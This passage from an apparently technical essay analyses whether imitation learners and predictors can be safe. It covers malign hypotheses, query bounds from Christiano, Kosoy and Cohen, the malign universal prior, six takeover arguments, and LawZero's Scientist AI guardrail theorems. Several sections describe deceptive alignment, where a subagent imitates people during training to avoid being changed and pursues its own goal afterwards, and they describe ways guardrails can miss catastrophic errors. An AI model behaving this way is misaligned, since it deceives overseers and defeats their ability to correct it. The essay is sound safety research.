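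The company could remove the difference by having the rep and the program write under the same neutral name. This would restore fairness only if clients couldn't tell them apart by other signs, such as reply speed, and disclosure rules might forbid it. Alternatively, the rep could write under the label "automated assistant" during training. The comparison would then be fair, but clients would believe the demonstrator was a machine, and her record under her own name would not show how safe she is under that label.

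The demonstrator can also become unfair over time. If the program handles 96% of the work, the rep may lose touch with her clients and answer its queries less well than if she had written every reply. Or she may be extra careful whenever the program calls her, because she assumes something has gone wrong. In both cases her policy depends on the query record.

The $\alpha/w$ limit on actions that the rep would never take holds even when the world treats identical actions differently depending on who takes them, as long as the class contains her policy. So Cohen and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they argue that it is unclear what imitation accomplishes in such a world.

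The inference from safe actions to safe outcomes fails, and deliberate attackers are one serious reason. Suppose a well-written fraudulent request fools the rep one time in a thousand. If she receives ten a year, she would be fooled about once a century. If fraudsters learn that a program is answering and send 10,000 a year, the program would be fooled about ten times a year, even if it is no easier to fool than she is.

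## Hypotheses that agree with the demonstrator until it matters

Besides fraudsters outside the program, its own hypothesis class may contain malign hypotheses, which predict as well as the truth for a long time and then err in a harmful way. The $\ln(1/w)$ bound limits the mixture's total error, but not when the errors occur. Suppose ten of the sales rep's next 10,000 replies could ruin the company if wrong. A single error at a random step has a 0.1% chance of falling on one of those ten. A malign hypothesis that errs only once, but on one of those ten, ruins the company with the same average accuracy.

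In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski proposes turning this worry into a mathematical problem. A rich hypothesis class contains some malign hypotheses, even if they are a tiny fraction of it. Learning keeps only the hypotheses that fit the data very well, and some malign ones do, so some may survive. This is a version of the inner alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that whatever a learning process selects aims at what the process was meant to produce. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019.

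A proof of safety must define what it rules out. Demski wants a definition that covers every dangerous hypothesis, even if it also covers some harmless ones. Generalisation error, meaning any error after training, meets this requirement because a learner that makes no errors makes no harmful ones. But a learner that rarely makes errors could still make one at a very important time, so he suggests weighting errors by importance. He also considers limiting how much a hypothesis may compute when in use, or checking whether it contains an explicit representation of a goal. He leaves open whether either would cover every dangerous case.

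### A thousand hypotheses and one bad decision

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example of how hard such hypotheses can be to guard against. A deterministic demonstrator faces $N$ decisions, and there are $N$ equally weighted hypotheses about her, so $w = 1/N$. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. Usually that hypothesis is wrong, and it is a different one each time. But at one unknown decision, it is the true hypothesis, and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action.

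The imitator can't tell the two kinds of decision apart, so it has to query. The demonstrator's answer refutes one wrong hypothesis at an ordinary decision and all the remaining ones at the catastrophic decision. With $N = 1{,}000$ and the catastrophic decision equally likely to come anywhere, the imitator needs about 500 queries on average and 999 at worst. The number of queries therefore grows like $1/w$ rather than $\log(1/w)$. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could avoid this and said the bound he had proved is worse.

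The classic bound holds throughout the example. If the mixture is updated on each of her answers, its total loss is exactly $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, regardless of the order of the decisions. If the catastrophic decision comes first, it accounts for all 6.9 nats. A program that followed the majority and never queried her would make its one mistake in a thousand decisions on the catastrophic one.

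In 2025, a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* offered to "maybe pay $400" for a post explaining how bounds of this kind could rule out malign hypotheses.

### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, answered Christiano with a rule whose cost depends on how much of the prior is malign. Let $\delta$ be a known lower limit on the prior weight of the truth, and $\varepsilon$ a known upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The demonstrator is deterministic and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The program first discards every hypothesis that weighs less than $\delta$. At each step it adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that her answers have not yet refuted, giving $p_0$ for those that predict 0 and $p_1$ for those that predict 1. Then it

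- takes action 0 if $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$ or $p_1 = 0$,
- takes action 1 if $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$ or $p_0 = 0$,
- queries her otherwise.

Removing the malign hypotheses would change the difference between $p_0$ and $p_1$ by at most $\varepsilon$. So whenever the program acts alone, it would have chosen the same action using only the benign hypotheses.

When the program queries, $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so her answer refutes nearly half of the surviving weight or more. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, less than $2\varepsilon$ is left. Each later query still refutes at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least $\delta$, so there can be at most about $2\varepsilon/\delta$ more. Leaving out the factor of 2, this gives Kosoy's estimate:

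$$\text{queries} \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

| Truth's weight $\delta$ | Malign weight $\varepsilon$ | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon/\delta$ | Queries, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-137}$ | 137 | 8 | 145 |
| $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-40}$ | 40 | $2^{100}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

In the first row, the malign hypotheses together weigh eight times as much as the truth, and 145 queries are enough, although $1/w$ is about $10^{42}$. In the second row, the truth has a disadvantage of 100 bits, and answering enough queries would take about 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second. No sales rep could write that many replies, so the estimate gives no assurance that the program could ever stop asking.

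Christiano accepted that Kosoy's rule settles how many queries exact Bayesian prediction of a deterministic person needs. But he thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more. For a person whose answers vary, he expected the number of queries to grow like $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, because malign hypotheses could then differ from the truth by small shifts in probability. If $\varepsilon/\delta$ were $2^{100}$, that would be about $10^{60}$ queries. Cohen was also wary of assuming that the deterministic case extends easily, since probabilities of error can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum.

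The rule also assumes that any predictor built only from benign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy had already pointed out that such assumptions can fail, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

### Can a malign hypothesis be shorter than the truth?

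If prior weights are proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, small alterations of the truth can't produce a ratio like $2^{100}$. Adding instructions that make the shortest program for the rep's policy err at some step halves its weight for each added bit. If the computer can tell where the added instructions end, then by Kraft's inequality the weights of all the altered programs sum to no more than the weight of the original. A large ratio therefore requires malign hypotheses that match her behaviour until they err and have shorter programs than her true policy does.

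Cohen doubted that such a route exists. A malign hypothesis has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. The part that computes what the demonstrator would do is itself a hypothesis, and he expected it to be shorter than the whole. His best guess was that the true hypothesis takes no more bits to specify than a malign one.

Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program containing it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If a person's behaviour can be compressed in this way, a malign program could itself generate the long direct description of her. He added that if models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits, or one part in ten billion, would not be surprising.

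Christiano remarked that if the malign hypotheses were longer, no special algorithm would be needed, because one could use the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

Demski firmly agrees with Christiano. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the claim that malign hypotheses must be more complex than benign ones "exactly wrong", because nobody knows how to prove it. To predict people, a hypothesis already has to describe beings that plan and pursue goals, so planning and goals of its own may add few bits. If it predicts text about the whole world, it may already contain a description of how programs like it are trained.

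Penalising slow programs doesn't obviously help either. One common scheme treats a program as one bit longer for each doubling of its running time, and the designer can make the penalty steeper. But a person uses roughly the same amount of computation for each action, so her total computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions. Any penalty that lets a program run for years will therefore also permit one as intelligent as a person.

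### How many queries Cohen expects

Cohen also expected few queries even if malign hypotheses do outweigh the truth. In Christiano's example, each answer at an ordinary decision refutes only one hypothesis, which Cohen found "preposterous" for real data. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses heavier than the truth to have predicted a different one. If each observation refutes a fixed fraction of the rival hypotheses, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of rivals.

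Christiano agreed that this would happen for a while. But the hypotheses that worry him err far too rarely for ordinary data to rule many of them out, so if any exist, the logarithmic phase must end. He also pointed out that if safety depends mainly on the early phase, that is the part someone needs to prove. Cohen replied that it might be hard to formalise except by writing his English argument in symbols and calling it "Assumption 2".

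Cohen thought that after the early phase, the number of queries depends on the number of separate steps at which surviving hypotheses err, not directly on their weight. A single query is enough to refute one hypothesis with a million times the weight of the truth, or a million hypotheses that err at the same step. He expected many malign hypotheses to err at the same steps.

Christiano answered that a malign hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the truth would come with about $2^{100}$ variants that are also shorter, since one could add any string of up to 100 bits to it. This count of programs is right, but it overstates the number of queries, because variants with meaningless additions make identical predictions and one query refutes them all. For the number of queries to approach $2^{100}$, the variants would have to err at $2^{100}$ different steps, and no agent will run for that many. The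 variants could still keep the query rate high for as long as anyone uses the agent.

The two also disagreed about whether such hypotheses could succeed by outnumbering the queries. Christiano argued that if there are a billion of them and people will tolerate only a billion queries, some harmful error should get through. Cohen replied that his program checks the predictions before deciding whether to query. If the truth is in its top set, any hypothesis there that gives extra probability to a harmful action only makes a query more likely. More malign hypotheses can therefore lead to more queries, but not to more harmful actions. This defence holds only if people are willing to keep answering.

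It also holds only if the true policy is in the top set. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, tested this with $10^{10}$ deterministic policies of equal prior weight. They all agree until one step, where every wrong policy takes the same fatal action. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the top set holds 10,000 policies, chosen arbitrarily because all are tied. The true policy is among them with probability one in a million, so the program almost certainly takes the fatal action without querying the demonstrator. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, the top set holds all $10^{10}$ policies, so the program queries the demonstrator, and a single answer rules out every wrong policy.

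This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is larger than $w$. But Holtman pointed out a disturbing consequence. If the fatal action kills the demonstrator, every later query goes unanswered, which the program records as her choosing to do nothing. Its posterior settles on policies under which she does nothing from then on, so the program stops acting and its behaviour matches hers perfectly.

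### Christiano's universal prior argument

In 2016, Christiano gave a reason to think that malign hypotheses could outweigh the truth. His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which includes all programs and favours short ones. A short program can produce intricate results. Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. Some short programs may therefore compute universes in which intelligent beings evolve.

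These beings might realise that people elsewhere could be using a universal prior to make important decisions, and that events in their own universe affect those people's predictions. They would then have a motive to produce data like the data those people are trying to predict. Wherever the two matched, the program that computes the beings' universe would predict as well as the true hypothesis, for as long as the beings wished.

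The argument depends on which explanation is shorter. A true explanation of the sales rep's emails has to specify the laws of our world and where in it the data come from, including the planet, office and inbox. Christiano thought specifying the location takes enough bits to leave "room for improvement". The beings would aim only at places where predictions matter, so a program describing their universe would narrow down the location without spelling out how.

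Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. In the argument, the beings choose at random from important worlds that they could exploit, but another hypothesis can sample directly from the same distribution, whatever it is, without positing any beings. That hypothesis explains the same data, and Cohen and Hutter expect it to be much shorter, because it doesn't have to describe a civilisation willing to carry out a resource-intensive scheme whose success it could never verify. Positing beings doesn't save bits on the location either. They would have to hit on the right inbox by luck, and the improbability of that adds as many bits as specifying the inbox would. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter consider Christiano's remark about room for improvement a mistake.

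Once the description length of the location cancels out, the two hypotheses differ in how much description they need to single out important worlds. A direct hypothesis has to define "important" in its own code. The malign one has to specify a universe that has a short description and in which beings evolve who care about such worlds. It is hard to say which is shorter, and nobody has calculated either length. Cohen and Hutter's reply does show that the malign hypothesis has to be shorter in this part, because it can't gain an advantage from the description length of the location.

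They add that if the explanation with the beings were the simplest, we ought to believe it about our own world. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, argues that the two cases differ because people know that any predictor they use is a machine inside their world. The universal prior does not include this knowledge, so it treats data from a robot's sensors as no more likely in advance than data from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants care only about decision-makers therefore gets an advantage under the universal prior that it would not have in our own reasoning.

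The post concludes that the argument is not obviously flawed, but lists many conditions that would have to hold for the beings to succeed. Their universe must be simple and produce life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes extra bits. They must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with other civilisations attempting the same. The author guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

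Another objection, raised as a puzzle in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program could neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. A reply to that post points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, and that a malign hypothesis only needs to use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. The objection is therefore much weaker against the cut-down predictors that someone could build.

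Kosoy suggested changing the prior to remove the malign hypotheses' advantage. Her version draws the laws of a world from a prior that favours short programs, and the rule for reading data out of that world from a separate prior that favours easy computations. Every hypothesis can then use a long description of the data's location with little penalty, so the beings would gain nothing from a shorter one. Christiano found this approach frightening because any remaining flaw in the prior might be exploitable. Kosoy thought most flaws would help the true hypothesis and its malign rivals about equally.

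### The other five arguments

Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments, including Christiano's, in their paper on imitation (*AI Magazine*, November 2025). Causing extinction would be a very poor imitation of any human, so they fairly demand that anyone who predicts it justify every step. But the examples with many hypotheses show that an imitator can be indistinguishable from a person in almost all of its decisions and still act differently in one.

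Two of the arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. In 2008 he argued that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. Those choices serve the goal of accuracy, and most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources, so the part of the predictor that makes the choices might try to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part needs a model of what its choices affect. A model in which they affect only the current computation explains every effect they have visibly had. A model in which they also affect the outside world needs an extra component, even if the predictor knows a lot about that world, because knowing what happens on Earth doesn't include knowing what would happen if the computer did something else.

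This reply makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely, but Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how many bits it would take to specify the extra component. If it took ten, the dangerous model would start with about a thousandth of the weight of the harmless one, which is not negligible when the possible outcome is a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that real computers can affect their surroundings in unintended ways, but consider it very unlikely that such effects would appear by accident.

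Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this if it means human reasoning, which is often lazy and far from optimal. But a planning routine only takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to get computers built by sending emails, no computers get built unless something sends the emails. The argument gives no reason to think that an imitator would carry out the plans it computes while simulating somebody. This reply seems the most convincing of the six because it identifies a missing step without relying on a guess about program lengths.

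The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that an imitator might learn "achieve X as well as possible" instead of "achieve X as a human would", because the first is often simpler. That premise is plausible, but data from real people quickly refute the simpler description, since even very thorough people stop well short of seizing the world's resources to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter consider the hypothesis that the demonstrator acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few. They call it "curiously cumbersome", which is an argument about its prior weight, and data can't refute it until one of the exceptional situations comes up.

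Gwern Branwen makes the argument in a 2022 short story, where a system comes to see its own past as the start of a tale about a superintelligent AI and continues the tale. Branwen considers this only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data normally favour the true explanation, which is that people wrote them. If someone deliberately set up such a tale, the imitator would continue it as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. This reply holds only if the system is still an imitator, so it would not cover one that further training had made better than people at reaching goals.

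The remaining argument, known as deceptive alignment, comes from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a network containing a subagent with its own goal. The subagent would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this could happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve systems trained by reward rather than by imitation.

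In the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger gave a simple model of why deception might have the higher prior weight. He compared two agents that both plan well, one with the intended objective $U_{\text{aligned}}$ and the other with some different objective $U_{\text{deceptive}}$. Writing $K$ for the length of the shortest description,

$$K(M_{\text{aligned}}) - K(M_{\text{deceptive}}) \approx K(U_{\text{aligned}}) - K(U_{\text{deceptive}}).$$

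The intended objective is long because it has to capture everything people want from the system. A deceptive agent can have almost any objective, including a very short one. If the difference in length were 100 bits, the second row of the table would apply. Kosoy objected that the model applies only if conditions during use differ from those during training. Hubinger thought that no competitive system could avoid such a difference.

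When a network is trained to imitate a person, the harmless alternative doesn't need an objective. It only has to compute what the person would do. The deceptive network has to compute that too, but it also contains a subagent that chooses whether to pass the imitation on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this subagent contributes nothing useful during training, because all it does is let the imitation through, which is trivial. Training would tend to replace it with something that always lets the imitation through, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent couldn't prevent this, since its only real choice is whether to pass the imitation on, which gives it almost no control over how its many parameters change.

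They also doubt that the subagent would acquire the beliefs it needs. Each computation in the network ends before the next update. A subagent whose only function is to improve predictions has little reason to model a world that continues after its computation ends, or to identify itself with a particular program on a particular computer.

The argument about wear is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on what the subagent believes. But it depends on how training changes a network, which nobody can determine from the prior. Cohen and Hutter admit that it also depends on the network's design and is "not a knockdown argument". When the subagent and the imitation use the same parameters, they expect training to favour the imitation gradually, which is a weaker claim.

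Demski objected to this way of settling the matter four years before the paper appeared. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he complains that people treat stories about how malign hypotheses might arise as the problem itself. He sees the stories as only illustrations of the problem, which is that nobody has a strong argument that such hypotheses won't arise. Cohen and Hutter place the burden of proof on those who predict extinction, which is reasonable in a debate about whether to expect it. But refuting six arguments doesn't provide the value of $\varepsilon$ that a company would need to use Kosoy's rule.

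## When the posterior is only approximated

Kosoy's rule and the querying imitator both use exact posterior weights, which nobody can compute for a rich hypothesis class. A laptop can compute them for the travel agency's 531,441 policies, but there are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, the length of only 125 characters of code. If the class contains all programs, no procedure can determine which ones will ever produce a prediction. Any real system therefore uses a substitute for the posterior, and a theorem about the posterior may not hold for the substitute.

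### What each substitute keeps

The figures below assume that the truth has prior weight $w = 2^{-20}$.

| Predictor | What limits its error | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 13.9 nats in total |
| Single best hypothesis | about $1/w$ | a million errors |
| Top few hypotheses | about $1/w$ | a million, but disagreement can trigger a query |
| Variational fit | nothing, if the fit leaves out the truth | none |
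| Network trained to output the mixture's predictions | average training error times $1/w$ | a million times the training error |

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen explains why following the single best hypothesis is much worse than using the mixture. Suppose 1,000 deterministic policies start with equal weight, and the true policy is last on the program's list. The program follows the first policy that the data have not refuted. If each wrong policy errs only once, at the step when the program is following it, the program makes 999 mistakes in a row. On the same data, a program that sampled its replies from the mixture would make about 6.5 mistakes on average, because with $r$ policies left, the mixture gives the wrong reply a probability of only $1/r$.

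The querying imitator keeps several hypotheses, which may require a lot of computation. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, since training a neural network resembles a search for the best one. Running enough hypotheses to catch the malign ones could then multiply the computation for each prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' prior weight to that of the true hypothesis.

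Variational inference picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a family simple enough to work with. "Closest" usually means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fit to the posterior, which hardly penalises omissions. If a fit leaves out hypotheses with combined posterior weight $s$ and is otherwise exact, its divergence is $-\ln(1-s)$. Leaving out a true policy with weight $2^{-20}$ therefore adds less than a millionth of a nat. But the $\ln(1/w)$ bound requires the true policy to have positive weight, so it no longer applies after this omission.

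A network can also learn to output the mixture's predictions directly. The programmers repeatedly draw a policy from the prior, use it to generate a history, and train the network to predict the next action. The average logarithmic loss is lowest when the network's predictions equal the mixture's. Suppose training comes within $\eta$ nats per step of that minimum. This gap is averaged over histories from every policy, and only a fraction $w$ of them come from the true one, so the network's average divergence from the mixture on the true policy's histories could be as high as $\eta/w$. If $\eta$ is one millionth of a nat, that is 1.05 nats per step, which exceeds the 0.69-nat loss from assigning probability one half to each of two replies.

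### More data or more computation

An approximate predictor can be wrong because it computes the posterior inaccurately or because the posterior itself is wrong about the world. More computation helps with the first error, and more data helps with the second.

In the discount example, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.63 that the sales rep grants the next discount, after she has granted one. If her true rate is 0.9, that prediction is off by 0.27, and only more of her answers, not more computation, can reduce the error.

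The classic theorems compare an exactly computed mixture with the truth as observations accumulate. A theorem about computation instead holds the data fixed and compares the network with the exact posterior as training continues. Even if training succeeds perfectly, the network will have the same errors as the exact posterior given that data.

### LawZero's predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues base a safety argument on convergence as computation increases. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, or at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, doesn't imitate a demonstrator. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes its aim as working out what is probably true rather than what a human would say next.

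The predictor $Q$ is a network that takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the claim appeared there on a certain date. The statement that the Earth is flat is separate and has its own probability. The prior $P_0$ covers causal models of the world and gives shorter models higher probability. This class of models must contain a correct one. After $n$ records, the target for $Q$ is the exact posterior $P_n$.

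*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains the intuition behind the safety argument. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and the posterior it is trained to approximate has no preferences about outcomes. The danger is that the network acquires a goal during training.

Bengio and colleagues impose two main requirements on training. First, it must minimise an objective $J$ that is zero at $P_n$ and positive for every other predictor. They state the conditions $J$ must satisfy but do not construct it. Second, no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Training may penalise a wrong forecast of what an answer would cause, but it may not favour a saved version of the network because its users fared better. If people later observe the effects of an answer, those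 observations can enter the dataset for a new training run.

The paper also formalises this second requirement as consequence-invariance. Relabelling future events while preserving the past and all prior probabilities must not change the training process. In one example, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, kept between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range is correct, so the predictor could steer the number by choosing among them. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer it towards 5 from both sides, because any pull to the right at position $z$ requires an equal pull to the left at $-z$. But it can steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection this property gives depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many there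 are.

### An assumed convergence and a short proof

The accuracy argument rests on Assumption 4.13. Let $Q_t$ be the predictor after $t$ steps of training, and let $\lambda$ be the distribution of queries it receives in use. The assumption is that for some tolerance $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero,

$$\lambda\bigl\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\bigr\} \to 0.$$

This is convergence in probability. Bengio and colleagues assume it, and give no rate.

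Proposition 4.14 concludes that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare. A confident mistake at level $\rho$ is an answer within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 when the posterior is more than $\rho$ away from that extreme. For $\rho = 0.02$, a predictor makes a confident mistake if it assigns a harm a probability below 1% when the posterior assigns it more than 2%. Every confident mistake involves a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between predictor and posterior, so once $\delta_t$ falls below $\rho/2$, all such mistakes lie in the set whose share is assumed to go to zero. The proof therefore supports the conclusion only to the extent that this assumption is justified.

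Suppose a trained predictor's answers are within 0.01 of the posterior on 99.99% of queries. Out of a million queries, about 100 will then have larger errors, and this accuracy rate doesn't limit how large those errors are. For example, the predictor might give a disaster a 0.1% chance when the posterior probability is 90%. If a bad answer would be catastrophic on 50 of the million queries, all 50 could be among those 100. Such queries are probably unusual, and a trained network is most likely to go wrong on unusual queries.

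Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. Because the possible queries are countable, convergence eventually reaches each one that has positive probability. But a query with a probability of one in a billion is guaranteed a good answer only once the share of queries the predictor answers badly falls below one in a billion.

The design also requires training to give a minimum weight to queries about harm. If that weight is 10%, an overall failure rate of 0.01% in training means that at most 0.1% of the harm queries fail. This helps, but the few harm queries that matter most could still be among those that fail.

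### Safety in the limit

Code around the predictor acts as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the code queries $Q$ for the probability of $H$ if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$.

Because the rule uses log-odds, a predictor can be within a tolerance set in ordinary probabilities and still have a large error in log-odds. Suppose that, according to the posterior, releasing an answer raises the risk of $H$ from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which raises the log-odds by 2.3. A predictor that gives one in 10,000 in both cases is off by at most 0.0009, well within the tolerance of 0.01, but the guardrail computes no rise and releases the answer.

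Appendix A of the paper gives a limit result without finite tolerances. Let $a_H(Q)$ be how much the log-odds of $H$ rise over the whole deployment when the guardrail uses $Q$, compared with never answering. This comparison uses probabilities from the posterior $P_n$. If $Q_t$ converges to $P_n$, and $a_H(P_n)$ is at most an acceptable level $A_{\text{safe}}$, then in the limit the deployed system's risk is also at most $A_{\text{safe}}$.

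The condition on $a_H(P_n)$ is a separate assumption, because many small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds, an event that started with odds of one in a million would end up with a probability of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask designers to check the condition for the whole deployment. The limit also needs a safety margin around $\alpha$. If the exact rise for an answer equals $\alpha$, a guardrail that uses the posterior withholds the answer, but one that uses a predictor releases it if the predictor underestimates the rise even slightly.

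### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training always stops before the limit, and the network could be dangerous at that point. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one with $a_H(Q) > A_{\text{safe}}$.

Training is random because the initial weights and the order of the data are random, so after $t$ steps there is a distribution $\nu_t$ over predictors. The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by their value of $J$. It uses two quantities:

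- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the initial distribution $\nu_0$.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on the factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

The proof adds up the bands:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \;\le\; \sum_B \nu_t(B)\, C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}.$$

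If one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a billion. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is just algebra once the limit on enrichment is granted. The hard part is showing that both the initial fraction and the enrichment are small.

Separating $C_{\text{bad}}$ from $R_{\text{shell}}$ is still useful. Suppose training only reweighted the initial distribution of predictors by their loss, as a Bayesian update would if random networks were the hypotheses. The dangerous fraction within a narrow band of loss would hardly change, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be close to 1. $C_{\text{bad}}$ therefore measures how far training departs from Bayesian reweighting in a dangerous direction. $R_{\text{shell}}$ plays a role like that of the malign share of the prior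 in Kosoy's rule, and it would matter even if training were perfectly Bayesian.

### Is $R_{\text{shell}}$ small?

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail lets a mental-health chatbot gradually harm its users only if the predictor misjudges perhaps 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

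Assuming that the errors are independent is misleading here, because a single defect can cause all 10,000. For example, if a predictor's estimate of harm doesn't depend on the chatbot's proposed message, the estimate is the same whether the message is sent or withheld, so the guardrail lets every message through. Training on harm queries would penalise this defect and might eliminate it from the lowest bands. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a maximum over all bands, including those of barely trained networks. If the defect alone makes a predictor dangerous and one in a million predictors in some band have it, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million.

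An appendix replaces the maximum with a separate bound for each band, and works out an idealised case. It treats a predictor's deviations from the posterior as a random direction in $d$ dimensions, roughly one per query. Harm depends on $m$ of these dimensions, and the predictor is dangerous if they contain at least a share $v$ of its total squared deviation. The average share is $m/d$. The paper bounds the dangerous fraction by

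$$\exp\left[-\tfrac{d}{2}\, D(v \,\|\, m/d)\right], \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

This formula is wrong as printed. For $d = 200$, $m = 2$ and $v = 0.1$, the exact fraction is $0.9^{99}$, or about 3 in 100,000, but the formula gives an upper limit of about 5 in 10 million. Swapping the two arguments of $D$ makes the bound valid. The main theorem does not use it, but the corrected version shows what the argument from high dimensions depends on. With $m = 100$:

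| Dimensions $d$ | Share of deviation needed for harm | Corrected bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.01% (the average) | no limit |
| $10^6$ | 0.1% (ten times the average) | $10^{-145}$ |
| $10^9$ | 0.0001% (ten times the average) | $10^{-145}$ |
| $10^6$ | 50% | about $10^{-150{,}000}$ |

A larger space of queries makes dangerous predictors rarer only if harmful errors must make up a fixed share of all the error. If harmful errors only need to be ten times larger than average, increasing $d$ a thousandfold does not make dangerous predictors rarer. The exponent stays at about 335 nats, or 3.35 for each of the $m = 100$ harm dimensions. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of training's enrichment to be of order $m$ as well, so enrichment could cancel this rarity entirely.

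They also recognise that real networks may not resemble the idealised case. Harmful deviations might not be rare if they lie in directions that are common among predictors with similar loss.

### Is $C_{\text{bad}}$ small?

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. Any enrichment has to come from an accidental correlation between danger and something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss.

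That removes the most obvious cause of enrichment, but enrichment could still happen by accident. Hubinger argues that a deceptive agent can have a much shorter objective than an aligned one, so deception may correlate with simplicity. If it does, and gradient descent favours simple networks more strongly than random initialisation does, training would enrich deceptive networks without using the consequences of their answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal-directed part inside the network, however it arose, would still have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

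The paper proposes testing whether gradients and similar features predict which networks in a band are dangerous, using some measurable stand-in for danger. People could also search for dangerous predictors in the bands where training ends. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not establish it. Direct sampling is infeasible in the bands that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss. The paper contains no experiments, and it concedes that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

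### Exclusions and objections

Most importantly, the theorem does not guarantee that $P_n$ gives a real hazard a high probability. Suppose the records contain no sign that a drug damages the liver. A perfect predictor then gives the damage a low probability, and the guardrail releases the recommendation. This predictor would not be dangerous by the theorem's definition, because that definition also uses $P_n$ and therefore relies on the same low probability.

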